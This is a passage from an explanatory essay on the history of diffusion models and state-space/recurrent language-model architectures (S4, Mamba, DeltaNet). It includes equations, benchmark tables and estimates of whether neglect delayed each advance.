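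x ← x + (δ/2) s(x) + √δ z, where δ is the step size.

This had not worked well for images because the walk starts from random pixels, far from any real picture, and a network trained only on slightly noisy images has learned nothing about such inputs. Song and Ermon therefore trained one network on ten noise levels, from very strong to almost invisible. They began the walk with the scores for the strongest noise and worked down, taking 100 steps at each level. The same approach failed to produce reasonable images when they used only the weakest noise.

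The usual measure of such images is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A fixed image-recognition network turns every image into a list of features. Let m be the average of these lists and C their covariance, which records how the features vary together, with subscripts r for real images and g for generated ones. Then

FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better, and two collections with the same averages and covariances score 0. Song and Ermon's model scored 25.32 on CIFAR-10. Two adversarial networks in their comparison, from 2017 and 2018, scored 36.4 and 21.7.

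If more researchers had worked on the problem, they might have found this sooner. The mathematics dated from 2010, and small images were enough to show the benefit. Song and Ermon cite two papers from 2014 that varied the noise level while training a denoising network, though the goal in those papers was to classify images.

But people with the right knowledge had come close and missed it. Vincent knew the link to score matching and co-wrote the 2017 paper on infusion training, a method much like diffusion, yet did not combine the two. Surya Ganguli, who co-wrote the 2015 diffusion paper, also worked on variational walkback. A few more people with the same background might have missed it too.

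The two lines of research were also strangely separate. Song told Quanta Magazine that he knew nothing about diffusion models when he and Ermon published, and that Sohl-Dickstein then emailed him to point out the connection. Song and Ermon presumably added their comparison with the 2015 method after that. The 2015 paper cites Hyvärinen's score matching among other approaches. Yet nobody seems to have joined the two methods for four years, though one interested reader who knew both could have done so.

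### What changed in 2020

Jonathan Ho, who had recently finished a doctorate at Berkeley, saw that Song's work could improve Sohl-Dickstein's model. He and two colleagues used a much stronger network, trained it to predict the noise instead of the mean of the previous image, and simplified the loss.

The full bound on the log-likelihood gives every step its own weight. For noise prediction, the weight is

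βₜ² / (2σₜ² (1 − βₜ)(1 − aₜ)).

With the noise schedule above and σₜ² = βₜ, an error at step 2 counts about fifty times as much as an equal error at step 500, even though the image at step 2 has so little noise that the remaining errors are nearly invisible. The simplified loss removes this weighting, so training gives more emphasis to the noisier steps that determine shapes and objects.

Ho and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on CIFAR-10 to see which changes mattered.

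| What the network predicts | Training loss | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the previous image | Full bound, width of the bell curve learned | 23.69 |
| Mean of the previous image | Full bound, width fixed | 13.22 |
| Mean of the previous image | Unweighted squared error | Training unstable or samples poor |
| Noise | Full bound, width learned | Training unstable or samples poor |
| Noise | Full bound, width fixed | 13.51 |
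| Noise | Simplified loss | 3.17 |

Noise prediction alone did not help (13.51 versus 13.22). The large improvement came from combining it with the simplified loss. The combination takes only a few lines of algebra and shortens the program, so it is a good example of an enabling trick that anyone with a working model could have tried.

The first row is closest to the 2015 recipe, in which the network learned both the mean and the width. With the 2020 network, that recipe scores 23.69, better than the adversarial network of 2017 and nearly as good as the one of 2018. So a better network would probably have made the original method competitive in those years, even without the new loss. The match is not exact, because Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues also learned the amount of noise at each step, though they had noticed that a fixed schedule seemed to work as well.

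Researchers may have overlooked the simplified loss because of how they measured results. It made the bound on the log-likelihood slightly worse, at 3.75 bits per colour value compared with 3.70, but cut the FID by three quarters (lower is better for both). Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues judged their models mainly by likelihood, and FID did not exist until 2017, so anyone who tried the simplified loss in 2015 and looked only at the likelihood would have rejected it.

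The score of 3.17 was the best for a model without category labels, narrowly ahead of the best adversarial network's 3.26. The lead means little, because Ho and colleagues trained the final model once, reported the best score during training, and had tuned their settings on the same dataset. Adversarial networks were still ahead on larger photographs, 256 pixels square. The best diffusion model scored 4.90 on bedrooms, compared with 2.65 for StyleGAN, and 7.89 on churches, compared with 3.86 for StyleGAN2. The model attracted researchers because it came so close to adversarial networks without their unstable training, and because few had expected it to. Ho and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously shown that diffusion models could make high-quality images.

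### Which parts existed in 2015

Much of the 2020 network came from other research, which makes those parts inputs. The table dates the main components by their first publication.

| Component | Date | Could a team have used it in 2015? |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 2009 | Yes |
| Link between removing noise and score matching | 2010 | Yes |
| Adam, the training algorithm | 2014 | Yes |
| A thousand small noise steps and their reversal | March 2015 | Yes |
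| U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and then restores its size | May 2015 | Yes, from May |
| Wide residual networks, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it | 2016 | No, but the first residual networks appeared in December 2015 |
| Self-attention and the Transformer's way of encoding position | 2017 | No |
| FID | 2017 | No |
| Group normalisation, which keeps signals at a steady size | 2018 | No, but similar methods existed |
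| Noise prediction with the simplified loss | 2020 | Yes, if someone had thought of it |

A U-Net suits diffusion because its output has the same size as its input. It reduces the image to a coarse version, where it can represent whole objects, then restores the full resolution, using direct connections to preserve fine detail. Ho and colleagues added self-attention at one of the coarser levels so that distant parts of the image could influence each other.

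They did not test how much attention contributed. They chose group normalisation over the older method only because it made the program simpler, so it was probably not essential. If a residual U-Net without attention was good enough, the last necessary component became available at the end of 2015, and more researchers could have saved up to four and a half years. If the model needed everything in the table, the last component became available in 2018, and they could have saved only a little over two years. The first case seems more likely for small images, because the network in the ablation could have got much worse and still matched the adversarial networks of 2017.

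### Training the 2020 model on cards from 2015

Ho and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model for 800,000 steps at 21 steps a second, which took 10.6 hours on a TPU v3-8, a Google machine-learning computer that they describe as similar to eight Nvidia V100 graphics cards. This is equivalent to about 85 V100-hours.

The best consumer graphics card in March 2015, Nvidia's GTX Titan X, cost $999 and could perform about 6.1 × 10^12 operations a second. A V100 can perform 15.7 × 10^12 a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers, about 2.6 times as many as the Titan X. With special circuits for less precise numbers, it can perform 125 × 10^12, about 20 times as many.

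We can also count the network's arithmetic directly. Running the network once on a CIFAR-10 image takes about 6 billion multiplications and as many additions, and training on the image takes three times as many operations. Training used 800,000 groups of 128 images, so it took about 3.7 × 10^18 operations in total, seven times as many as AlexNet. A Titan X running at 33% of its top speed, the efficiency assumed for AlexNet, would have finished in about three weeks.

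| Assumption | One Titan X | Eight Titan X cards |
|---|---|---|
| V100 at its ordinary speed | 9 days | 1 day |
| Direct count, 33% efficiency | 22 days | 3 days |
| V100 at its highest speed | 72 days | 9 days |

The last row is too pessimistic because no program keeps the special circuits fully busy. The figures for eight cards assume that the work divides perfectly. A single card might also have had to split each group of images to fit it into memory. None of this does much to change the conclusion that a doctoral student could have trained the model in 2015.

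Finding the right design would have taken more computation. Ho and colleagues list fewer than twenty alternatives, including losses, noise schedules and dropout rates, and they left several other settings at their first guess. Twenty runs of three weeks would have taken over a year on one card, or about two months on eight. Each FID calculation requires 50,000 generated images, which would have taken about three and a half more days on one card. Unreported failures could easily multiply these figures, but a laboratory with $10,000 for graphics cards could still have done the work in a year or so.

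Larger images would have been harder. The standard bedroom model trained for 12.6 days on the TPU, equivalent to about 20 months on one Titan X or 11 weeks on eight. The model for face images of the same size needed about a fifth of that time. A well-equipped group could have trained either model, but would have had few chances to correct mistakes.

In 1997 only one machine in the world could have trained AlexNet in weeks, whereas in 2015 thousands of people had a GPU that could train this diffusion model.

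### The authors' explanations

Sohl-Dickstein says of the 2015 method, "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting", and the poor quality of its images is an obvious reason. Ho told Quanta Magazine that he knew he had to produce great-looking samples to get the community's attention, and that he thought this was the most important thing he could do at the time. Neither researcher blames hardware, and both accounts fit the cycle of poor results and few researchers that neural networks went through in the 1970s.

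Another problem was that too few people knew about the earlier method. Song had not heard of it, even though he was a doctoral student working on generative models at Stanford, where Sohl-Dickstein had invented diffusion a few years before. More researchers working on diffusion would have helped partly by telling others about it.

These recollections date from after the success, and an inventor may remember being overlooked more clearly than being wrong about what mattered. But the dates support them. Song and Ermon published in July 2019 and Ho and colleagues in June 2020, so once someone had noticed the connection, one small team combined the two methods within eleven months. The papers may also have appeared so close together because something both teams needed had just become available. Better network designs are the most likely candidate, but most of what the teams used is in the 2015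 part of the table.

### After the take-off

Other researchers soon made the method faster and improved its results. In October 2020, Jiaming Song and two colleagues at Stanford published a way to skip most of the steps, so the same trained network could generate images 10 to 50 times faster. A month later, Yang Song and colleagues described both approaches with a single set of equations and reduced the FID on CIFAR-10 to 2.20. In May 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI beat the leading adversarial network on ImageNet photographs, with an FID of 4.59 compared with 6.95.

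Tero Karras and colleagues at Nvidia had created StyleGAN, the strongest family of adversarial networks. By June 2022 they too had turned to diffusion. Their model achieved an FID of 1.97 on CIFAR-10, about 40% better than the score from two years earlier, and needed 35 passes through the network to make an image instead of 1,000.

OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 appeared in April 2022 and Stable Diffusion in August. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists later uses, including video, proteins, new materials and weather forecasts.

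This pace is some evidence that a larger group could have improved the method earlier, since many of the advances came from better equations rather than better chips. But the newcomers of 2021 knew that diffusion worked, and it would have been harder to recruit people in 2016, before researchers knew this.

An earlier success would not necessarily have brought the popular products forward by the same amount. DALL·E 2 and its competitors also needed a network that could relate written descriptions to pictures, and hundreds of millions of captioned images to train it on. Large models of that kind appeared only around 2021. If someone had published Ho's results in 2017, researchers would have had a good image generator three years sooner, but products that make pictures from written requests might have arrived only a year or so sooner.

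### Diffusion for text

Something similar happened later with text, on a smaller scale. Most language models are autoregressive, which means they generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A diffusion model can instead revise all the tokens together. Researchers had to adapt the method for text, because adding a little noise to a pixel makes it slightly brighter or darker, but there is no similar way to change a word by a small amount.

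The first attempts, in 2021, used discrete diffusion, which corrupts a text by replacing tokens with blanks or random tokens. In 2022, researchers turned to continuous diffusion. They represented each token as a list of numbers (an embedding), added ordinary noise to the numbers, and trained a network to recover them. This let them use the tools that others were developing for images. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, lists nine papers on this approach from 2022, including two he co-wrote.

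Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*, measured how far diffusion models lagged behind autoregressive ones on text. They trained both kinds with compute budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP and chose the best model size for each budget. The diffusion models, called Plaid, improved with scale at about the same rate as the autoregressive ones, but needed 64 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The largest Plaid model, with about a billion parameters, predicted text better than the smallest GPT-2, which is roughly an eighth of its size.

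Gulrajani and Hashimoto also tested each of their techniques by removing it while keeping compute the same. The full method had a loss of 3.89.

| Version | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 3.89 |
| Half the compute | 4.01 |
| Without learned embeddings | 4.54 |
| Without restricting predictions to mixtures of real tokens' embeddings | 4.25 |
| Without a learned noise schedule | 4.17 |
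| Without the network's own previous guess as an extra input | 3.98 |
| Their version of CDCD, a 2022 method | 4.23 |

Halving the compute raised the loss by 0.12, so the improvement of 0.34 over CDCD was equivalent to nearly three doublings of compute, or a factor of roughly seven. This conversion is crude, and it favours Plaid because CDCD was not designed to optimise likelihood. Still, if one paper could gain a factor of seven, the remaining factor of 64 did not prove the approach hopeless. Two more improvements of that size would have closed most of the gap. Each test used only about 10^18 FLOP, twice the compute used to train AlexNet, so a small group could run enough of them to look for such improvements.

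According to Dieleman, almost all new research on diffusion for text after 2023 used the discrete form. He suggests several reasons, which he calls highly speculative. The success of ChatGPT may have made researchers care more about raw performance, and discrete diffusion resembled the autoregressive models they wanted to match. The factor of 64 also looked very bad at a time when people judged language models mainly by how efficiently they trained. The preference for the discrete form may even have been chance. Dieleman had left the subject to build image and video generators at Google.

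Interest in continuous methods returned in 2025, first with mixtures of the two forms. Dieleman lists ten papers on purely continuous methods from early 2026 and that spring. He thinks this is mainly because continuous models are easier to distil, which means training a second network to do in a few steps what the first does in many.

When a discrete diffusion model fills in several blanks at once, it chooses each token independently, so if "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, it can produce "New Angeles". Taking more steps avoids this problem but makes the model slower. A continuous model updates all the embeddings together, so even a single step can in principle keep the two words consistent.

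Much of the revival relies on flow maps, a technique that trains a network to jump directly from noise to the finished output. Flow maps matured in 2025, largely outside research on text, so even if more researchers had worked on continuous text models in 2024, they could not have counted on having the technique. Dieleman adds that the theory had become easier to learn and that faster language models had become more commercially valuable.

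Neglect better explains another part of the gap. Several of the 2026 papers build on recipes from 2022 and 2023, including CDCD and Plaid, and two of them report that continuous diffusion now competes with discrete diffusion. One of the two updates Plaid with improvements borrowed from discrete models. The belief that discrete methods were better may therefore have persisted partly because more people had been improving them. Dieleman similarly writes that the outcome may depend on how strongly researchers believe in an idea and how hard they try.

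Dieleman is fond of continuous diffusion and was disappointed when people abandoned it, so he has a reason to favour this explanation. He also acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Many of these papers score generated text with a separate autoregressive model, and researchers can improve that score by making the text less varied. The methods in the newer papers match or beat discrete diffusion, but autoregressive models still dominate. Neglect delayed continuous text diffusion by about two years at most, and it is not yet clear how much that delay mattered.

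## State-space models and the return of recurrent networks

When diffusion models were receiving little attention, they competed with adversarial networks. State-space models faced stronger competition because by 2020 almost everyone who trained large language models used the Transformer. State-space models are a kind of recurrent network, an older family that reads a sequence one element at a time. The most successful recurrent network before the Transformer was long short-term memory (LSTM).

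### One recurrence and three ways to compute it

At step k, a state-space model combines its old state hₖ₋₁ with the new input uₖ, then calculates an output yₖ from the result:

hₖ = A hₖ₋₁ + B uₖ

yₖ = C hₖ

The state is a list of N numbers. A is a matrix, an N × N table of numbers, and B and C are lists of N numbers. Training adjusts A, B and C.

Suppose the state is a single number, with A = 0.5, B = 1 and C = 1, and the inputs are 4, 0 and 2. The state starts at 0 and becomes 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 0 = 2, then 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3. Every step takes the same amount of computation, however long the sequence already is. This suits text generation, which produces one token at a time.

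During training, the whole text is available from the start, but a GPU that processes it one step at a time leaves most of its units idle. One remedy is to compute the outputs directly from the inputs, without computing the states. The third output in the example is also a weighted sum of the inputs, 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 3. In general, the weights are CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, and they are the same at every position. Sliding one set of weights along a sequence is a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform can compute for a sequence of length L in roughly L log L operations.

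The convolution works only if A, B and C stay the same throughout the sequence, but a parallel scan works even if they change. Each step multiplies the state by a number a and adds a number b, so the three steps in the example can be written as (0.5, 4), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 2). Two steps in a row, (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), have the same effect as the single step (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂). The first two steps therefore merge into (0.25, 2), and merging this with the last one gives (0.125, 3), which takes the state from 0 to 3 as before. Different processors can merge different parts of the sequence at the same time. With enough processors, 1,024 steps take about ten rounds of merging, and about ten more to fill in the states in between.

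An LSTM can't use either shortcut. It applies a nonlinear function to its state at every step, so you can't combine two steps into one of the same form.

Attention is easy to run in parallel, but it compares every pair of tokens. For a text of a million tokens, that means 500 billion comparisons, whereas a state-space model makes a million updates. Gu and colleagues found that their state-space model, S4, trained 1.6 times as fast as a Transformer on sequences of 1,024 elements. At 4,096 elements, it was 5.2 times as fast and used an eleventh of the memory.

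### HiPPO and the matrix A

A state-space model with an ordinary matrix A has a poor memory. If A is the single number 0.9, the influence of an input shrinks by a tenth at every step. When the model reads a 784-pixel MNIST digit one pixel at a time, the first pixel's influence at the end is 0.9^784, or about 10^−36. If A is 1.1, the influence grows to about 10^32 instead.

Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, worked out which N numbers best summarise everything the model has read so far. They treat the past inputs as a curve and store the coefficients of the polynomial that fits it best. One coefficient gives the average, a second adds a straight-line trend, and further ones add finer detail. When a new value fₖ arrives, the coefficients c change by a linear rule:

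cₖ₊₁ = (1 − A/k) cₖ + (1/k) B fₖ

If rows n and columns j are counted from 0, the entries of A are √((2n+1)(2j+1)) below the diagonal, n + 1 on the diagonal and 0 above it. The entries of B are Bₙ = √(2n+1). For three coefficients, the rows of A are (1, 0, 0), (1.73, 2, 0) and (2.24, 3.87, 3). With only one coefficient, A and B are both 1 and the rule computes a running average. For example, if the first two values average 3 and the third is 9, then k is 3 and the new average is (1 − 1/3) × 3 + 9/3 = 5.

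HiPPO did not depend on new mathematics, since the polynomials it uses date from the eighteenth century. Gu and colleagues derived the update rule of a similar design, the Legendre Memory Unit of 2019, as a special case of HiPPO. That earlier design came from models of biological neurons. It is hard to name a new input that made both designs possible, although two groups finding similar rules within about a year could mean there was one.

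Gu and colleagues then used the HiPPO matrix as the starting value of A in a state-space model. In the S4 paper, they report that replacing a random A with this matrix in one of their earlier models raised accuracy on MNIST digits, read pixel by pixel, from 60% to 98%. An LSTM already scored 98.9% on the same test, so the change only made state-space models competitive. On colour photographs from CIFAR-10, also read pixel by pixel, an LSTM scored 63% and a Transformer 62%, while S4 had a large lead over both at 91%.

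### The fast algorithm of S4

The earlier model needed far too much computation and memory, because it performed N² operations at every step and had to store the whole state for every step. If A were diagonal, with zeros everywhere off the diagonal, each number in the state would update separately and the work per step would fall from N² to N.

A change of coordinates can make the HiPPO matrix diagonal, but it involves numbers as large as 2^(4N/3), where N is the number of values in the state. For N = 64, that is more than 10^25. Because 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, rounding errors would swamp the result.

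Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the matrix into two parts. One can be made diagonal without producing huge numbers, and the other is a simple correction built from two lists of N numbers. They then calculated the Fourier transform of the convolution's weights rather than the weights directly, which replaces repeated multiplication by A with a matrix inverse at each frequency. The Woodbury identity, a formula from 1950, handles the correction inside the inverse. This leaves a sum of simple fractions, which numerical analysts already had fast and stable methods for computing. An inverse Fourier transform then recovers the weights.

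Total work is roughly proportional to N + L instead of N²L. For the largest layer timed, a training step fell from 141 milliseconds to 4.75, and memory use fell from 13 gigabytes to 34 megabytes.

They tested S4 on the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six tasks with sequences of 1,000 to 16,000 elements. In the hardest task, Path-X, the model receives a 128-by-128-pixel picture one pixel at a time and must decide whether a line connects two marked points. Every earlier model had done no better than guessing. S4 scored 88% according to the paper's text and 96% according to its table, apparently because the table includes later runs. Its average over all six tasks was 80% in the text and 86% in the table, while the best earlier model in the comparison averaged 59%.

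S4 predicted text slightly less accurately than a Transformer of the same size, but generated it 60 times as fast. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, S4 had a perplexity of 20.95, compared with 20.51 for the Transformer. Perplexity measures prediction error as the number of equally likely words a model would be choosing among, so lower is better.

### A simpler network with similar scores

Much of this algebra soon turned out to be unnecessary. By March 2022, *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces* had reported that a plain diagonal matrix worked as well as S4's. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023), Orvieto, Smith and colleagues started from an ordinary recurrent network and changed it step by step until it matched S4.

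The table shows accuracy in per cent on three of the six tasks. In ListOps, a model must compute the result of nested operations on lists of digits. Pathfinder is a smaller version of Path-X.

| Version | CIFAR-10 by pixel | ListOps | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | 69.9 | 43.9 | Chance |
| Without the curved function | 72.2 | 50.4 | Chance |
| Diagonal matrix of complex numbers | 86.5 | 58.8 | Chance |
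| Form that keeps the state from growing | 87.2 | 59.4 | 93.5 |
| Tuned starting values | 88.1 | 59.4 | 94.4 |
| Rescaled inputs | 89.0 | 60.2 | 95.1 |
| S4, for comparison | 91.1 | 59.6 | 94.2 |

Each diagonal entry is a complex number with a size r and an angle θ. The size sets how quickly an input fades from the state, and the angle sets how fast its influence oscillates. Orvieto and colleagues wrote r in a form that always stays below 1, so the state cannot grow without bound, and initialized it close to 1, so that inputs fade slowly.

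Another problem is that old inputs pile up when r is near 1. For random inputs, the state's variance grows to 1/(1 − r²) times that of one input, or about 50 times when r is 0.99. Multiplying each input by √(1 − r²) cancels this growth. Path-X also required small starting angles. With both changes, the network scored 94.2% on Path-X and averaged 86.3% over the six tasks, compared with 86.5% for S4.

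The polynomials of HiPPO were therefore only one way to find good starting values. Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015) had come near the simpler recipe in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*. They started the recurrent matrix as the identity, which leaves the state unchanged from one step to the next, but they kept a rectified unit inside the recurrence, which ruled out a parallel scan. The rescaling follows the same reasoning as the rule for initial weights that LeCun recommended in 1998. The network around the recurrence used residual connections and normalisation, which other researchers had introduced by 2016.

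So a team could have assembled this network around 2017, four years before S4. But Orvieto and colleagues, who included S4's inventor, Albert Gu, already knew that a linear recurrence could solve these tasks. A team in 2017 would have lacked both that knowledge and the Long Range Arena, which appeared in 2020.

### Selection and the GPU-aware scan of Mamba

S4 did well on sound and images but less well on text, because it treats every input the same way. A listener can ignore an "um", but a model with fixed A, B and C adds it to the state like any other word. Gu and Dao measured this with a copying task in which a few important tokens lie at random positions among blanks. A network with S4 layers got 18% right. They then let the network calculate some of its parameters from each input, which they called selection, and it got 97% right.

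Selection works mainly through the step size Δ, which in the original continuous-time equations is the time between two inputs. In the simplest case, with one number in the state, the update is

hₖ = e^(−Δ) hₖ₋₁ + (1 − e^(−Δ)) xₖ.

If Δ is 0.01 for some word, the state keeps 99% of its old value and the word barely changes it. If Δ is 5, the state keeps less than 1%. Mamba calculates Δ, B and C from the current input.

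With this change, A, B and C no longer stay fixed, so the model can't use the convolution and must use a scan. Mamba's state holds 16 numbers for each number in the input, and a GPU would spend most of its time writing those states to its main memory and reading them back. Gu and Dao's program instead loads the parameters into the small, fast memory on the chip, runs the scan there and writes only the outputs to main memory. Backpropagation also needs the intermediate states, which the program recalculates instead of storing. This made the scan 20 to 40 times faster than a standard version, and faster than the best attention program for texts longer than 2,000 tokens.

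Gu and Dao's largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged 63.3% on a set of common-sense and language tests. Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text, scored 59.1% at the same size and 61.7% at 6.9 billion parameters. The comparison slightly favors Mamba because Pythia used an older recipe. Gu and Dao report that Mamba matched the strongest Transformer recipe they knew, on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

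### What a team could have built in 2017

The scan itself was much older. Guy Blelloch, a computer scientist, described it for recurrences of this kind in 1990. Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, wrote a GPU program for it three months after the Transformer paper and used it to train a recurrent layer with an input-dependent gate:

gₖ = σ(U xₖ + b)

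hₖ = gₖ hₖ₋₁ + (1 − gₖ) iₖ

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and iₖ is a function of the current input. If gₖ = e^(−Δ), this is the same update as Mamba's simplest case, as Gu and Dao prove. Martin and Cundy's network took about ten hours of training on one GPU to learn to recall the first element of a sequence a million steps later. A standard LSTM had not learned the task after several days.

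Researchers working with ordinary texts had little reason to switch to the program, though. The scan ran up to 40 times faster than a step-by-step program on sequences of 65,536 steps, but it was slower at 256 steps. Language models of the time typically processed sequences of a few hundred tokens.

Martin and Cundy's layer also kept only one number per channel in its state, while Mamba keeps 16. Gu and Dao's tests of Mamba variants with about 370 million parameters give an idea of how much the smaller state hurt performance.

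| Parameters that depend on the input | State size per channel | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10.93 |
| Δ | 1 | 9.88 |
| Δ | 16 | 9.81 |
| Δ, B and C | 1 | 9.73 |
| Δ, B and C | 16 | 8.71 |

The second row is closest to the 2017 design, and it already has almost half of the improvement from 10.93 to 8.71. From there, a larger state alone would have brought almost no benefit, and making only B and C depend on the input would have brought a little. The two changes help much more together, as the noise prediction and the simplified loss did in diffusion models. This makes the improvement harder to find by changing one thing at a time, so more people trying combinations would have raised the chance of finding it.

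This result did not depend on HiPPO. Gu and Dao found that random starting values for A gave the same perplexity, 8.71, as the values derived from HiPPO. The work on polynomials and S4 gave researchers confidence in linear recurrences, but a team could have developed something like Mamba directly from the 2017 gate.

The necessary computing power was available by 2017. A common rule for balancing model size against training data is 20 tokens per parameter, so training a model of 370 million parameters takes about 1.6 × 10^19 operations. Eight of Nvidia's V100 cards, which went on sale that year, could have done this in five days at a third of their ordinary speed. One card could have trained a model of 125 million parameters in four days, and English Wikipedia had roughly enough text for it.

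By this period test, a larger research effort could have produced Mamba up to six years earlier, in September 2017 instead of December 2023. The gain would probably have been smaller, because somebody would have had to choose this design over many others, write the fast GPU program and repeat the training dozens of times. Still, a lack of chips or data does not explain the gap, and running the synthetic copying task on a single GPU would have exposed the weakness of fixed parameters.

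### DeltaNet and the three years it waited

DeltaNet, published in 2021, is a recurrent model whose state is a matrix S. It builds on linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. Linear attention represents each element of a text as a key k and a value v, and adds all these pairs into one matrix. This causes a problem when a key appears twice, because its values are summed. If the stored value is 5 and the new one is 8, a later look-up returns 13.

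DeltaNet first looks up the value it already has, then adds only the difference:

S ← S + β (v − S k) kᵀ

The factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct. With β = 1 and a key of length 1, the look-up afterwards returns exactly 8. Widrow and Hoff used this rule to train their single layer of neurons in 1960. Here it updates the model's memory as the model processes its input.

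The update is linear in S, so a parallel scan should work in principle. But merging two steps means multiplying full matrices, which takes about n³ operations for n × n matrices. Martin and Cundy had restricted their scan to diagonal matrices for this reason. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) solved the problem by writing the products of these matrices in a compact form that numerical analysts had known since the 1980s. DeltaNet then trained fast enough for language models of moderate size and did well against other recent recurrent models.

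Neglect is a plausible cause of this three-year wait, because the mathematics was old, the GPUs of 2021 were adequate and the benefit appeared in models that a university could train. But the wait was also short enough to be ordinary, since few people can both devise such an algorithm and program a GPU to run it efficiently.

### Why researchers worked on attention instead

Many researchers were trying to process long sequences with less computation, but most of them altered attention. The S4 paper's comparison on the Long Range Arena included eleven Transformer variants from the benchmark's creators alone, and Gu and Dao describe the research on efficient attention as enormous. On the recurrent side, Gu co-wrote the papers on HiPPO, S4, the network of Orvieto and colleagues, and Mamba. Since one person co-wrote so many of the main papers, the field was probably small, although several other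 groups had joined by 2023.

Researchers had good reasons to prefer attention in 2018. LSTMs trained slowly and were hard to scale up, while the Transformer trained in parallel and gave the best results. The Transformer also consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do best, so it suited the available hardware.

The computation attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, but this hardly mattered for short texts. In a standard Transformer layer of width H reading L tokens, comparing the pairs of tokens takes about L/(6H) times as much computation as everything else. That ratio is a twelfth for 512 tokens and a width of 1,024, and about 20 for a million tokens and a width of 8,192. A substitute for attention that needed less computation was therefore worth little until people wanted models to read very long texts. If someone had published Mamba in 2019, researchers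 could have studied it four years longer, but companies might not have used it much sooner.

Software reinforced the preference. Gu and Dao could not report full results for two rival recurrent models on texts of 8,000 tokens because no efficient programs existed for running them. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in 2025, mostly use layers from Mamba-2, Mamba's successor. But according to Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0*, IBM also offers one conventional Transformer for platforms that cannot yet run the mixed design.

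### Recurrent layers in large models

Small experiments could not show whether these layers would work in the largest models. The Chinese company MiniMax took the risk of trying them at that scale at the end of 2023 (李, 2026, *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*). Zhong Yiran, who led the design, had worked on linear attention since 2021 and was almost certain it would succeed. By Zhong's estimate, the company's founder, Yan Junjie, gave it about an even chance, and the project would use more than 80% of MiniMax's research resources.

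A model with 15 billion parameters and only linear attention performed nearly as well as a Transformer. Larger models of this kind had trouble finding exact details in long texts, because a fixed-size state cannot hold every sentence word for word. MiniMax therefore put one layer of full attention after every seven linear layers. It did about 3,700 trial training runs before committing to the final model, MiniMax-01, which has 456 billion parameters and came out in January 2025.

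In October 2025 the company went back to full attention for a later model, M2. The mixed design had fallen behind on multi-hop reasoning, which means combining facts from different parts of a text, and the benchmarks used for MiniMax-01 had missed this weakness. VentureBeat describes the damage as crippling. 李 adds that the team could fix it in small experiments but feared that other weaknesses would appear only at larger scale. MiniMax (2025) concluded that the kinds of attention that need less computation were not yet clearly better than full attention in a commercial system.

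Many readers concluded that efficient attention had failed. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) replied that MiniMax had not said so, though the author's own team was investing in mixed designs. MiniMax moved away from full attention again in June 2026 because it required too much computation for AI agents, which accumulate long records of searches, code and error messages. Its model M3 uses sparse attention, which keeps the whole history but uses only part of it for each calculation. The company reports that at a million tokens, M3 needs about a twentieth of the previous model's computation per token.

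Other makers kept the recurrent layers. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses Kimi Delta Attention, a descendant of DeltaNet. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, an earlier experimental model. K3 scored 57 on an index of test results from the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

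Gated DeltaNet adds a forgetting gate to DeltaNet, and Alibaba has used three layers of it for each layer of attention. *Alibaba publie Qwen3.6-27B qui bat Claude 4.5 Opus sur Terminal-Bench* describes this arrangement in a model from April 2026. By August, the company had replaced the remaining full attention in one model with sparse attention.

| Model | Date | Layers with a fixed-size state | Other layers |
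|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 7 of every 8, linear attention | Full attention |
| IBM Granite 4.0 | October 2025 | Most, Mamba-2 | Full attention |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | April 2026 | 48 of 64, Gated DeltaNet | Full attention |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Kimi Delta Attention | Attention with compressed storage |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | August 2026 | 3 of every 4, Gated DeltaNet | Sparse attention |
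| GLM-5.3-Flash (Zhipu) | By September 2026 | 34 of 45, Kimi Delta Attention | Sparse attention |

The makers mainly want to save memory and computation. IBM's *Hybrid thinking* quotes a product manager who puts the memory saving at up to 70%. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot AI claims 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute for K3, but that figure covers the whole design, not just the recurrent layers. Every model in the table also keeps some form of attention.

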